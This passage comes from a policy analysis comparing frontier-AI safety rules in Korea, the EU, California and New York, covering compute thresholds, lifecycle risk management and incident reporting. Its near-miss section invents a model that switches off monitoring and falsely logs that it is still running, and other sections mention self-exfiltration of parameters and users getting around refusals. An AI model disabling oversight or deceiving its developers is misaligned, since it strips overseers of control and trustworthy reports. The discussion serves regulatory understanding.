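The model that starts at 9.95 × 10^25 is an awkward case for Korea. If the ministry treats an extra 1% of training as substantial, a small firm takes on every duty for a model that someone else almost entirely built. If it does not, the model is above the threshold and no company is responsible for it under Article 32. With a numerical limit like the EU's, the small firm would at least know whether the duties applied to it, though the gap in responsibility would remain.

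The model that starts at 1.5 × 10^26 creates the reverse problem, because its original developer already has the Korean duties. According to BSA's account of the draft, a company that modifies an AI takes on the duties only if its changes bring the AI within the article. This model is already within it, so a company that made it much more capable would apparently have no duties.

It is unclear how California's statute applies to the main example. The statute's total includes the original run, so the finished model is over the line. But the statute also defines a frontier developer partly by the computing power the company itself has used or intends to use. The second company's own share is only 7 × 10^25 FLOP, so it could argue that it is not a frontier developer.

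### Should the modifier bear the whole duty?

BSA objects that the modifier lacks access to the original training data and to the model's design, test results and known limitations. The modifier nevertheless has to document the model, while the original developer, which knows more about how it was built, has no duties under Article 32. BSA would limit the modifier's duties to the risks from its own changes. It also asks that the original developer not be held automatically responsible for risks that later changes create.

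If the ministry accepted both requests, nobody in the main example would have to assess the risks from the original training. The first company would be exempt because its model was too small, and the second because it had not created those risks. Some risks would also be hard to assign to either company. For example, the original model might have learned a lot about viruses from scientific papers but been poor at planning experiments. If the second company's training made it good at planning, the danger would come from both companies' training combined.

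There is a reasonable case for making the modifier responsible for the finished model. Much of risk assessment is testing what a model will do, and the modifier can run those tests without knowing the model's history. It can also choose which model to build on, and a company about to spend tens of millions of dollars on training can demand documents first. If modifiers had only partial duties, two companies could split a large training run so that neither had to assess the whole model. Casper and colleagues would counter this by treating companies in a formal partnership as a single developer, but that would not catch a company that downloads an open model and trains it further.

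BSA's objection is much stronger for duties that cover past decisions. A company cannot reconstruct how someone else chose training data two years earlier, so a rule requiring this would produce guesswork. The EU reduces this problem by requiring providers to tell companies that build on their models about the models' capabilities, limitations and training data. If the ministry keeps its rule, it could require the modifier to assess the finished model in full but report only what the modifier can find out about the original training.

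### Had any model passed 10^26 when Korea's law took effect?

In January 2026, Korean officials said that no existing model met the conditions of Article 32, and Vice Minister Ryu wrote that no superintelligent AI of around 10^26 FLOP existed.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the training of large models, estimated in June 2025 that Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, had taken about 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train. If that is right, at least one model had been trained with more than four times the Korean compute threshold before the law took effect.

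Ryu may have meant that no model had reached 10^26 operations, treating that number as the mark of superintelligence. Epoch AI's estimate contradicts that claim, and the conditions on technology and risk don't resolve the contradiction, because they don't affect how many operations it took to train a model. Or he may have meant that models of that size existed but none was superintelligent, which is compatible with the estimate.

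The broader claim, that no model met all the conditions, is easier to defend. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, and newer models had overtaken it by January 2026, so it may no longer have counted as the most advanced technology. But the claim holds only if every leading model was below 10^26. That could be true if the leading developers had found much more efficient methods, but it is unlikely because they had also been increasing their compute.

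The risk condition offers a simpler explanation. The newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun reported that the safety duty was a response to the possibility of highly advanced AI escaping human control. An official thinking of that danger could honestly say that no model posed it in January 2026. But the Decree's risk condition covers more than loss of control, so the officials may have applied a narrower test than the Decree's.

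The exception for computation that did not improve the model is a much less likely explanation, because a company would have to leave out more than 78% of a 4.6 × 10^26 total to bring it below the threshold.

The reports in The Korea Herald, Kyunghyang Shinmun and ZDNet Korea do not include the ministry's own estimate of any model's compute. The ministry may not have had one, since it had announced it would hold off on fact-finding investigations for at least a year. Companies can therefore learn from the statements how the ministry was inclined to read the law, but the statements are weak evidence of how much compute any model had used.

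### How outsiders estimate training compute

Companies rarely publish how much compute they used to train their leading models, so most public figures are estimates. Epoch AI prefers to estimate compute from the number of parameters and the size of the dataset, or from the number of chips and how long they ran. If a company discloses neither, Epoch AI uses the model's performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability.

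Estimates from hardware can vary widely. Suppose an outsider knows that a company trained a model on 100,000 H100 chips, but not for how long or how efficiently. If the chips ran for 60 days at 30% of their peak speed, the total would be about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. If they ran for 120 days at 50%, it would be about 5.1 × 10^26, more than three times as much. Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, and both totals are above Korea's threshold. With a quarter as many chips, the totals would be about 3.8 × 10^25 and 1.3 × 10^26, and the outsider could not tell whether the model was above the threshold.

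Grok-3 probably passed the 10^26 threshold. The estimate of its compute would have to be too high by a factor of 4.6 for the model to fall below it. An error of that size is possible when a company has published few details, but it would be larger than the spread in the hardware example.

Estimating compute from benchmarks also requires assuming that a developer gets about as much ability from its compute as other developers do. The estimate will be too high for an unusually efficient developer and too low for a wasteful one. Such estimates cannot serve as evidence that compute predicts ability, because they depend on assuming that it does.

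Image and video generators are harder still to assess, because no standard benchmarks exist for the leading ones. Google, for example, released Veo 2 with results showing how often people preferred its videos to those of competitors. Epoch AI therefore judged each leading service individually, based on user preferences and the developer's computing power.

Neither developers nor outsiders have published compute estimates for the leading closed models of 2026. Several are likely above 10^26, since the leading developers were already working near or above that level in 2025, but any outsider's figure for a particular model is a guess. The EU has an advantage because its notification rule requires providers to give the Commission a number.

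### How many models are over the line?

By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that it estimated were trained with at least 10^25 FLOP. The number must be higher by now, because new models keep joining the list and a model's training compute never falls. The list also leaves out models that companies have kept secret.

The provider of a model on Epoch AI's list has duties in the EU only if the model is also general-purpose and on the EU market. The European Commission uses a separate, lower compute figure as a guide to whether a model is general-purpose. The model should have been trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and be able to generate language, or turn text into images or video. A model that meets both tests can still be too narrow to count as general-purpose. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP that can only transcribe speech.

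Timing also reduces the number of models with immediate duties. If a provider placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025, it has until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline probably applies to most of the 33 models, but the provider of a similar model released in September 2025 had duties at once.

Forecasters expect the number of models above these thresholds to grow quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a study from the Centre for the Governance of AI, estimates that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 will have exceeded 10^26. Even the low estimate for 10^25 is about three times Epoch AI's count from 2025. Epoch AI projected about 10 models above 10^26 by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. Both forecasts are based on past trends in spending and hardware, so a fall in investment or a shortage of chips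 would lower the numbers.

Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with a large number of models or raise their thresholds over time. In the EU, this growth would probably bring more requests for exceptions. The Commission expects the level of ability that counts as "most advanced" to rise, and it considers how far a model is above the threshold when judging a request. In 2028, a provider with a model at 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP could plausibly argue that dozens of others were far ahead. The provider would still have all the duties for systemic-risk models until the Commission accepted that argument, because submitting a request does not suspend them.

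## What must a developer do to manage risk across a model's life?

Suppose that on 4 January 2027 a company approves a training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP. It earned $2 billion in 2026, so it is a large frontier developer under California law. It plans to sell the general-purpose model in all four jurisdictions from 4 October, and the model will meet Korea's conditions on technology and risk. All four laws then require some form of risk management across the model's life, from design and training through release and use to withdrawal.

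The laws require different documents, which are read by different people. The EU column below applies to a company that follows the Code of Practice, which is voluntary, dates from July 2025, and sets out one way to comply with the AI Act.

| Stage | EU | California and New York | Korea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning and training | Safety framework, for the Commission's AI Office | Frontier AI framework, on the company's website | The company's own risk records |
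| Use inside the company | Part of the assessment before release | Regular summaries, for the state | Unclear if the company never offers the model to others |
| Release | Model report, for the AI Office | Transparency report, for the public | Results of the risk work, for the minister |
| Updates | Revised model report and framework | New transparency report after a substantial change | Revised results, under a 2025 draft |

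### Which of these rules bind

Korea's rules consist of the Act and, below it, the Enforcement Decree, ministerial notices and guidelines, according to *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, law firm Baker Botts' summary of the September 2025 drafts. The Act and the Decree bind the company, but the safety assurance guidelines of 22 January 2026 do not. The ministry may revise the guidelines as law, technology or risks change, according to Digital Policy Alert.

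Article 32 leaves the methods for carrying out its duties to a ministerial notice. The Draft Notice would set binding methods, but it was still a draft in August 2026, when BSA asked the ministry to delay it until the working group on the Act had finished. Without a notice in force, a company must identify, assess and mitigate risk with no binding rules on how to do so.

In the guidelines' suggested order, the company first settles whether Article 32 applies and who is responsible. It then identifies the reasonably foreseeable risks at each stage of the lifecycle, evaluates them and mitigates them. It sets up continuous monitoring, decides how staff will report incidents to managers, and prepares its results for the ministry. The draft came with worked methods, examples and forms, including advice on red-teaming. *Publication of Draft Public Notices and Guidelines* (2025), a summary by another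 law firm, Bae, Kim & Lee, says the draft also referred to EU and US standards. A company that already follows the EU's Code could probably reuse much of its work in Korea.

The ministry has changed its definition of risk. The 2025 draft defined risk as the possibility that using an AI system would infringe fundamental rights or endanger public safety, and limited it to technically foreseeable cases. In BSA's English filing, the 2026 definition combines how probable an infringement of someone's "life, body, or fundamental rights" is with how serious the harm would be. BSA's Korean filing, *「인공지능 안전성 확보 의무 이행방법에 관한 고시」 제정안* (2026), quotes a fuller definition, which begins with "across the whole AI lifecycle" and refers to the safety of life and body.

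Under the 2025 draft, a risk had to come from using the system, so a thief who copied a partly trained model created no risk until somebody ran the copy. The 2026 draft removes that wording, so the company would have to consider the theft itself as part of the lifecycle. The new definition, as BSA quotes it, also drops the limit to foreseeable cases, which now appears only in the non-binding guidelines. Nobody can assess a risk they cannot foresee, so the ministry should restore the limit.

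Korea also has detailed lifecycle rules for "high-impact" AI, which come from Article 34 and are separate from the Article 32 rules. Under the drafts that Baker Botts describes, the operator of a loan-screening system, for example, would name a responsible manager, plan how people can interrupt the system, keep an overview of its training data, publish the main points of its risk plan and keep its documents for five years. These duties suggest what Korean officials expect of a well-run company, but they bind a frontier developer only if its AI is also high-impact.

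In the EU, Article 55 of the AI Act requires every provider of a systemic-risk model to evaluate it with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (red-teaming). The provider must also assess and mitigate systemic risks from the model's development, sale and use. It must track and report serious incidents, and provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Code exists because the article contains little detail about procedure.

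Kodama and Chen report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the Code's Safety and Security chapter and that Meta declined. A company that declines must show by other adequate means that it complies with Article 55. The Commission suggests that such a company compare its own measures with the Code's and explain the gaps, and warns that it may receive more requests for information and for access to its models. Signing is voluntary, but a company that refuses will probably still have to explain its measures by reference to the Code.

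### Planning: a framework before there is a model

The company in the example knows on 4 January that its model will pass the EU threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 18 January. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a plain-language summary, lists the later deadlines. The company has four weeks from the notification, until 15 February, to confirm its Safety and Security Framework. The AI Office must receive a complete, unredacted copy within five business days of that, by 22 February. The company must also confirm the framework at least two weeks before launch, but for a model due in October the February deadline comes first.

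If the run starts on 1 February, the framework is due two weeks into training and almost eight months before release. This timing is useful because the company must write down what it would regard as too dangerous before it knows how its model will score, so it can't fit the limits to the result.

The framework sets out when the company will test the model, how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, which safeguards go with each level of risk, and who is responsible for each part of the work. It also explains how advice from governments and other outsiders affects decisions. The company has to forecast when its models will exceed the highest risk level they have reached so far, and give its reasons and assumptions. For example, it might predict that a model will be able to break into well-defended networks by the end of 2027. If the safeguards for such a model would take a year to build,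 the company should already have started building them.

California requires a developer to publish its frontier AI framework on its website. According to Kodama and Chen, the framework covers risk assessment, security and the developer's work with third parties. Publishing the framework makes it legally binding, and the developer can be fined for breaking its commitments.

Both the Code and the Californian law also deal with the people who do this work. Signatories of the Code must give risk staff enough resources, keep them independent, and let employees challenge decisions openly. A large frontier developer in California must give anyone who uses its anonymous reporting channel a monthly update on the investigation. An engineer who finds a dangerous result shortly before launch will be very unpopular, so rules like these largely determine whether the result reaches the people who decide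 on the release.

### Training: early tests and locked doors

A training run of 3 × 10^26 FLOP spread evenly over 150 days passes the EU threshold after 5 days and the Korean one after 50, on 23 March. On a strict reading, the company has no Article 32 duties before that date. But once the model is in scope, the company must deal with risks from the whole lifecycle, including the design and the first weeks of training. It should therefore keep records from January, because without them it will struggle to explain in April why it chose its training data.

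Under the Code, the company runs light, mostly automated tests at trigger points that it sets in its framework. These can depend on elapsed time, training compute, development milestones, how many people can use the model, how much computing power it has while running, or what tools it can reach. If the company tests the model after every 5 × 10^25 FLOP, it will run six tests, 25 days apart. If the model's abilities jump surprisingly between two tests, the company should assess it in more depth.

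The light tests are a compromise. A full evaluation takes weeks, and its results would be out of date by the end because the model would have changed. A light test might miss a dangerous skill that only appears when experts work patiently with the model. Frequent light tests therefore make most sense as a warning system, and the company should not treat the absence of a warning as proof that the model is safe.

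A thief who steals the parameters gets the model without any of the safeguards around it, so protection has to start during training as well. The Code requires the company to set a "security goal" that states which attackers it will keep out. These must include insiders and outside attackers who do not work for a state. The Code counts the model itself as a possible insider that might try to copy its own parameters out of the company's computers. Foreign intelligence services are not part of this minimum, but the company must add any other attackers it expects given what its models can do, and it is hard to see how the developer of a leading model could leave those services out.

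California has no such minimum. A company must describe how it prevents people inside and outside the company from changing or transferring unreleased model parameters without permission, and then do what it described. A company with modest security would satisfy that provision if it described its security accurately, but it would fall short of the Code.

### Evaluation: what to look for, and with what tools

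The main training run ends on 1 July. Before the company can judge the finished model, it has to decide which risks to consider, and the laws list different ones.

| Risk | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Yes | Yes |
| Cyberattacks | Yes | Yes, if autonomous |
| Loss of control | Yes | Yes |
| Harmful manipulation of people | Yes | Not listed |
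| AI committing murder, assault, extortion or theft on its own | Not listed separately | Yes |

The Code's four risks are a minimum. The company must also compile a wider list of possible risks from incident reports, information about the model and guidance from the AI Office, and identify any other systemic risks. The Korean provisions that BSA quotes contain no comparable list, but their reference to fundamental rights could cover large-scale discrimination or loss of privacy, which California's list leaves out. A company using one assessment for all four jurisdictions would have to combine the risks that each covers, and Korea's would be the hardest to define.

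For each systemic risk, the Code requires developers to set out scenarios for how the harm could come about. In a cyberattack scenario, a criminal with little training might rent access to the model, get around its refusals, and use it to shut down a hospital's computers. Testers use the scenario to decide what to measure. If the criminal's main difficulty is moving from one hacked computer to the rest of the network, testers will learn almost nothing about the risk from a quiz about hacking terms.

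The company then gathers evidence, which it can do by giving the model tasks, attacking it, or comparing people who have its help with people who do not. It can also build a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a bad trait so that they can study it. Some evidence, such as records of past incidents and interviews with experts, does not involve the model. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, since planned tests cover only the abilities that someone thought of in advance.

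Kodama and Chen list what the Code says evaluators should have, where it is appropriate and compatible with security:

- a version of the model with few safeguards, if one exists, along with its written reasoning and its internal calculations
- information about the training data, the model's instructions and earlier test results
- enough time before release, with at least 20 business days recommended
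- enough computing power, staff and engineering help

The version of the model with few safeguards is the most important item. When an ordinary chatbot refuses to write an attack program, the tester can't tell whether it could have written one. A user who gets past the refusals will be able to use whatever ability the model has, so testers need to measure that ability directly.

For a launch on 4 October, evaluators should have the model by about 6 September, 20 business days earlier. Four weeks is short for a serious study. Recruiting participants for a test of whether the model helps beginners do laboratory work, for instance, could take that long by itself. The Code also expects the company to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the new model is "similarly safe or safer" compared with one that has already gone through the process.

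### A worked example: help with cyberattacks

A risk tier is a range of measured ability or estimated risk that determines what the company must do when a model falls within it. The Code requires measurable tiers, including at least one that the company's models have not reached. The tiers below are invented. To assign a model to a tier, the company builds 20 simulated business networks with realistic defences, gives common hacking tools to the version of the model with few safeguards, and counts how many networks the model takes over without human help.

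| Tier | Networks taken over | What the company must do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Under 10% | Release with ordinary safeguards |
| 2 | 10% to under 50% | Filter requests for attack code and watch accounts for misuse |
| 3 | 50% or more | Give the full cyber abilities only to vetted security firms, and strengthen protection of the parameters |
| 4 | 50% or more of a harder set, built to the standard of a power grid | Stop development and release until it has safeguards that it can show to be effective |

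The model takes control of 8 of the 20 networks, or 40%, which puts it in tier 2. But with a sample this small, a standard 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 22% to 61%, if the networks are a fair sample of those the model might meet, so the model could easily belong in tier 3.

The Code therefore requires safety margins to allow for abilities that emerge after the assessment, testers who failed to draw out everything the model can do, and users who get around the safeguards. Suppose the company's framework treats any score of 35% or more as tier 3. The model scored 40%, so the company must restrict the model's cyber abilities even though the score was below the tier 3 threshold itself.

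A larger test would help with only part of the problem. With 200 networks and the same success rate, the interval narrows to about 33% to 47%, entirely below 50%. The company could then be fairly confident about how the model performs today with these tools, but it would still know little about how the model will perform next spring, when someone may have built better tools for it. The choice of 35% is a judgement, and another careful company might have picked 25%.

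The Code also calls for an estimate of how likely and how severe the harm would be. For example, if 500 criminals a year try to use the model for attacks and the safeguards stop 98% of them, 10 get useful help. At a 40% success rate, they carry out 4 break-ins. If they would have managed 1 without the model, the model has added 3. At $20 million each, that is $60 million of extra damage a year.

If the safeguards stop only 90%, fifty criminals get help, they succeed 20 times instead of 5, and the extra damage rises to $300 million. The company can't reliably know in advance whether 98% or 90% is right, and the number of criminals is even less certain. This is why the Code accepts estimates in words or on a rating scale. An estimate of "moderate, with wide uncertainty" can be more informative than a dollar figure based on three guesses, though it is harder for outsiders to dispute.

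After adding the tier 3 safeguards, the company must assess the risk again. If its red team gets past the new filters in an afternoon, the company needs to strengthen the safeguards, restrict access to the model or delay the launch. Under the Code, it may proceed with development or release only if it has found the risks acceptable, both individually and together.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

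None of the four laws sets a numerical limit on acceptable risk, so none settles whether $60 million of extra damage a year is acceptable. The company chooses the limit, and the laws differ in what happens when it chooses a bad one.

Suppose the company moves the start of tier 3 from 50% to 80% and drops its margin. The model is now well within tier 2, so the company can sell the model's cyber abilities to everyone. In California, the company would have to publish the new figure and follow it. A regulator could punish it for breaking its framework or making false statements, but the law has no standard for judging whether 80% is too high.

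In the EU, the company would have to justify the 80% to the AI Office. The duty to mitigate systemic risk comes from Article 55, so the Commission could conclude that a company had broken the law even though it followed its own framework. This legal standard is binding but loose, and its strictness will depend on the officials who apply it. They will have to explain why the figure should have been 50% instead of 80% to a company that knows far more about its model than they do.

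Korea also imposes the duty directly, since Article 32 requires the company to mitigate risk regardless of its own policy. But neither the article's summary nor the parts of the Draft Notice that BSA quotes specify how far the company must reduce risk. The ministry could accept nearly any reasonable effort or demand a great deal, and the company would find out only when it submitted its results.

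California's vetoed SB 1047 would have gone further than any of these laws, because it would have banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Courts routinely judge whether car makers and doctors acted reasonably, but they draw on long experience of what careful ones do, and frontier AI has little of that yet. Published frameworks could provide some of it if they become detailed enough to compare. A company whose limit for cyber ability was far looser than all its competitors' would then find it harder to call that limit reasonable.

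### Months of use inside the company

The company's own engineers start using the model in July, three months before any customer does. They let it write code, run experiments and work for hours without supervision. It may have access to the systems that hold its own parameters, which no customer would get. Filters designed to stop criminals help little here, because the danger is that the model does something harmful while helping an honest employee.

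California requires a large frontier developer to send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets and communicates in writing. In the example, the developer uses the model internally for three months before release, so the first summary covering it would be due at about the time of release. On a longer schedule, the state would not receive that summary until customers already had the model.

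A company must send the state a summary of "any assessment", so under this duty alone, a company that made no assessments could send nothing. The statute reduces this problem by requiring the published framework to cover internal use. If a company promises in its framework to make an assessment before engineers give the model access to sensitive systems, it must do so. How much information the state receives still depends on how much the company promised.

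The Code covers internal use in a different way. Its trigger points can depend on who has access to the model and what tools the model can use, so a framework could require a new test when the number of employees using the model rises from 50 to 5,000. Its security rules also treat the model itself as a possible insider threat. But the AI Act excludes models still in research, so the Code works best for a model the company plans to sell, like the one in the example. If the company decided in September never to sell it, the basis for the EU duties would become doubtful.

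Korea's Draft Notice refers to the model's whole lifecycle, which suggests that the company must consider what happened in these three months. But a company that never offers its model to others may have no duties.

This is a serious weakness of the EU and Korean rules. A company may keep its most capable model internal for months before releasing it to the public, and a model that does AI research may be worth more to the company if it is kept secret. California's summaries give little detail, but people outside the company at least learn from them that an assessment took place.

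### Release: a report for officials or for the public

Before launch, the company sends the AI Office its Safety and Security Model Report, which covers this model rather than the company's general approach to risk, as the framework does. The report sets out the risks the company identified, how it analysed them, what outside evaluators found, how the model behaves and which safeguards the company chose. In the cyber example, it would include the result of 8 networks out of 20, the reason for the 35% rule and the outcome of the red team's attack on the filters.

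The AI Office receives more detail than the public does. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, signatories publish high-level summaries of their frameworks and model reports when this is needed to reduce risks, and a "similarly safe or safer" model is exempt.

California requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of one. The basic report gives details such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and say to what extent outside evaluators took part.

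A public report lets researchers, customers and competitors spot a weak argument, and there are far more of them than officials. But a full account of how the model broke into 8 networks would greatly help anyone who wanted to repeat it, so a responsible public report has to leave out some of the strongest evidence. A confidential report can include that evidence, but only a few people will ever check it. The two systems complement each other well, and a company that sells in both places has to satisfy both.

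Under Article 32, the Korean company or its local representative sends the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The provisions BSA quotes do not require anyone to publish them. If that remains so, the Korean public would learn less about the risk plan for a frontier model than about the one for a loan-screening system, whose operator would have to post the plan's main points online.

### After release

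Users will do things with the model that no tester tried. The Code requires the company to keep monitoring the model, for example by collecting complaints, paying people who report flaws, logging use in ways that protect privacy, and checking social media posts and public code repositories. This evidence can show that an estimate was wrong. If the company assumed that its filters stopped 98% of criminals and account records suggest 90%, it should redo the calculation that gave $60 million.

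The company must also give enough independent researchers free access to the most capable versions of its models, including ones with few safeguards, unless it gives them an equally safe substitute. It may not use the researchers' work to train its models without their consent. It also may not sue them or cut them off for testing in good faith, as long as they protect sensitive data, do not disrupt the service or endanger the public, and disclose flaws responsibly. Researchers can normally publish within 30 business days, though a company can ask for longer if publication would create a serious risk.

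These protections matter because the usual terms of service forbid much of what safety researchers do. An automated filter can't distinguish a researcher who tries to make a chatbot plan a cyberattack from a criminal, so the researcher might lose the account in the middle of the test.

The company must repeat the full assessment if its reasons for finding the risks acceptable no longer hold, or if the way people use the model or build it into other systems changes substantially. This applies even if the model's parameters stay the same. Suppose that in March 2028 the company connects the same model to a tool that scans the internet for insecure computers. With the tool, the product on sale takes over 13 of the 20 simulated networks, or 65%, compared with 40% in the old report. A rule that required reassessment only after new training would not cover this change, because the tool added no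 training compute.

The company must also review the framework itself at least once a year after launch, or sooner after a serious incident or a near miss. The review covers whether the framework is good enough and whether the company has followed it. Any revision needs a version number, a date and an explanation, so officials can see if the company loosened a limit shortly before one of its models would have exceeded it.

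Korea's September 2025 draft called for new submissions at set times, including every year and within a month of a material change or a new risk, according to Baker Botts. The ministry may have changed these deadlines since. The one-month deadline would suit a product that changes twice a year, but a company that alters its service every week would need to know which changes are "material". The meaning of that word could be disputed as much as the meaning of "substantial" already has been.

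Withdrawal is the least developed stage in all these rules. The Code requires the company to protect the model's parameters until it retires the model or releases them publicly. The company must also keep its safety records for at least ten years, so the 2027 tests will remain on file until at least 2037, probably long after the model has been withdrawn. The records could then show whether a harm that nobody understood at the time came from a risk the company knew about.

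A company that publishes a model's parameters cannot later withdraw them. Anyone can copy them, remove the model's refusals and run it without the company's filters. If a risk turns out to be unacceptable, the measures in the Code include restricting use and taking the model off the market, but neither will recover the copies. The company therefore needs a wider safety margin before an open release than before a closed one. In the cyber example, it should assume in its calculation that the safeguards stop almost nobody.

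### Is it only paperwork?

BSA argues that companies would waste effort if they prepared risk assessments and documents under the Draft Notice now, because the ministry may soon change the rules. The waste should be modest for many companies, because most of the expense of a risk assessment is in testing the model, and a company can use the same tests for the EU, California and Korea. It would be greater for a Korean developer that sold only at home and had never written such an assessment.

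BSA also warns that the Draft Notice could lead companies to assess fewer risks, because a company must report an incident when a "risk" becomes real and may therefore have more to report if it looks for more risks. But the definition that BSA quotes does not depend on which risks the company has listed. If the model kills someone, the risk to life has become real whether or not the company wrote it down. Assessing fewer risks would not reduce the company's legal duty to report, though it might make the company less likely to notice when that duty applies.

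A deeper objection is that a company can produce every document on time without changing any decision. The company chooses which risks to assess, writes the tests, sets the limits and reports that its model is within them, so even a long report doesn't prove that anyone would have stopped the launch.

A written promise is easier to enforce when it is specific. A framework might say, "We will apply appropriate safeguards where the risk warrants them," or it might say, "We will not give the public full access to a model that takes over 35% or more of our test networks." If a model scores 40% and the company plans to launch it without restrictions, an engineer can easily show a breach of the second promise but can't show a breach of the first. Kodama and Chen count a violation of a company's published safety policy as a violation of California's SB 53, so on their reading the law protects her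 if she reports the breach to the authorities.

A law that punishes a company for breaking its own promises gives the company's lawyers a reason to prefer vague promises to precise ones. The most careful developer therefore takes on the most legal risk. New York's requirement for more detailed frameworks should help a little. The Code's requirement for measurable tiers should help more, because a vague promise contains nothing to measure.

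There has been little time to see how the rules work in practice. California's law has applied only since January 2026, and the Commission could not enforce the EU duties until August that year. Korean officials said in January 2026 that no model met the conditions of Article 32, so there may be nothing to examine there yet.

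## What counts as a safety incident, and when must it be reported?

Korea's Draft Notice, the EU's rules and California's SB 53 each require developers to report some safety incidents to officials, but they define those incidents very differently. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a company must report the theft of a model's parameters even if no one has misused them yet, while in California it usually doesn't have to. If a model discriminated against thousands of loan applicants, its developer might have to report this in Korea and the EU, but it fits none of California's categories.

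### Three definitions

Korea's draft, as translated by BSA, defines an "AI-related safety incident" as one in which an AI's malfunction or a "similar cause" turns a risk into reality or seriously harms public safety. The draft defines risk in terms of a person's life, body or fundamental rights, so an event also qualifies if the AI infringes any of these. The ministry set a minimum severity for harm to public safety but none for harm to an individual. Read literally, the definition covers a chatbot that reveals one person's home address.

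Whether an incident must be reported may also depend on its cause. BSA's Korean filing uses *jangae* for "malfunction", a word that usually means a fault or an outage. If a criminal gets a model to write a working attack program, it is unclear whether anything has malfunctioned. The ministry could say that the model's refusals failed. But if the developer never trained the model to refuse such requests, there were no refusals to fail, so the least careful developers would have the strongest argument against reporting.

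The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these results:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

This definition doesn't require a malfunction, so it covers misuse better than Korea's. The word "indirectly" also extends it to harm caused through a long chain of events, such as a nurse giving the wrong dose because a model summarised a patient's notes badly. The word "irreversible" narrows the definition considerably. If an attack on the power grid leaves a city dark for a day before engineers restore the supply, the disruption is serious but reversible, so the company would have to report it only if it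 also caused one of the other kinds of harm. The Code of Practice adds a category for serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model parameters.

California lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, changes them or steals them, and death or injury follows
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
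- a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

BSA's version of the category for parameters also includes property damage or loss. Kodama and Chen mention only death and injury, and their version is probably the safer guide because they cite the enacted statute section by section. The difference could matter because parameters are themselves valuable property. Under BSA's version, a company might have to report a theft simply because it lost money.

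The following table applies the three definitions to invented events, assuming that each law covers the model and that the company follows the EU's Code.

| Event | Korea's draft | EU | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model gives a wrong dose and a patient dies | Yes | Yes | Probably only if the developer had lost control of the model |
| A thief copies the parameters, with no harm so far | Probably not | Yes, under the Code | No |
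| The model rejects thousands of loan applicants because of their sex | Yes, if bias counts as a malfunction | Yes, if it breaches an EU law that protects fundamental rights | No |
| A criminal uses the model to black out a city for a day | Yes, if misuse counts as a "similar cause" | Only if the blackout causes death or other serious harm | Only if the harm is catastrophic and the model acted largely on its own |
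| The model hides from its developer that it has switched off monitoring | Probably not | Probably not, unless it amounts to a serious security breach | Yes, if this shows a materially higher catastrophic risk |

California's list is the narrowest for harm to individuals. It was designed for catastrophes, and a company may not have to tell the state about a single death caused by an ordinary mistake. Korea's list is the broadest for harm to individuals, but also the least certain, because its scope depends heavily on how the ministry interprets "malfunction" and "fundamental rights".

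### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have caused serious harm but did not, through luck or because someone stepped in. In a hypothetical case, a company's engineers use a new model for three months before it goes on sale. One night, an engineer leaves the model working on a program to make it run faster. The model switches off the monitoring software that slows the program down, and writes in the log that the monitoring is still running. Another engineer notices this the next morning, before it causes any harm.

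In California, it could be a critical safety incident if a model deceives its developer to switch off monitoring, even if nobody is injured. The model must have deceived the developer, so the company would have nothing to report if the model had switched off the monitoring openly. Deceiving a customer would not count either. The behaviour must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, and the company is the first to judge whether it does.

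California also excludes deception that occurs in a test designed to elicit it. This is sensible because developers run such tests often, and having to report every deception they elicit would discourage testing. But the exclusion depends on the test's purpose. If a model deceives its developer during a test of its programming skills, the company can't rely on the exclusion, even if the model behaved exactly as it had in an earlier deception test.

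The EU covers near misses less directly, through the Code's requirement that a company review its safety framework after one. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the near miss must "demonstrate materialized systemic risks", which is an odd phrase, since the harm in a near miss did not materialise. The AI Office might learn of the near miss from the company's reasons for any changes to its framework, but it might never hear of it if the company decides that no changes are needed. The exception is the theft of model parameters, which the Code requires companies to report whether or not harm has followed.

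Korea's draft appears to exclude near misses, because a risk must be "actually realized". However, the Korean wording might still cover some of them. It defines risk by the possible infringement of the safety of life and body, and a patient whom a machine nearly kills has arguably lost that safety for a moment. The ministry probably did not intend this reading, which would make very many events reportable.

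Near misses are useful because they usually far outnumber disasters and often have the same causes. Aviation regulators collect reports of near-collisions for this reason. If one in 50 failures of a particular kind injures someone, 50 such failures have a 36% chance of injuring no one. A regulator that heard only about injuries would then not know about the fault.

Deciding which near misses matter is difficult because a developer's models make mistakes constantly, and an engineer can imagine a way for many of them to lead to disaster. Urgent reports would therefore be a poor fit for near misses. A list every three months, with a few lines on each event, would give officials most of the benefit with much less work.

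### From a warning sign to an explanation

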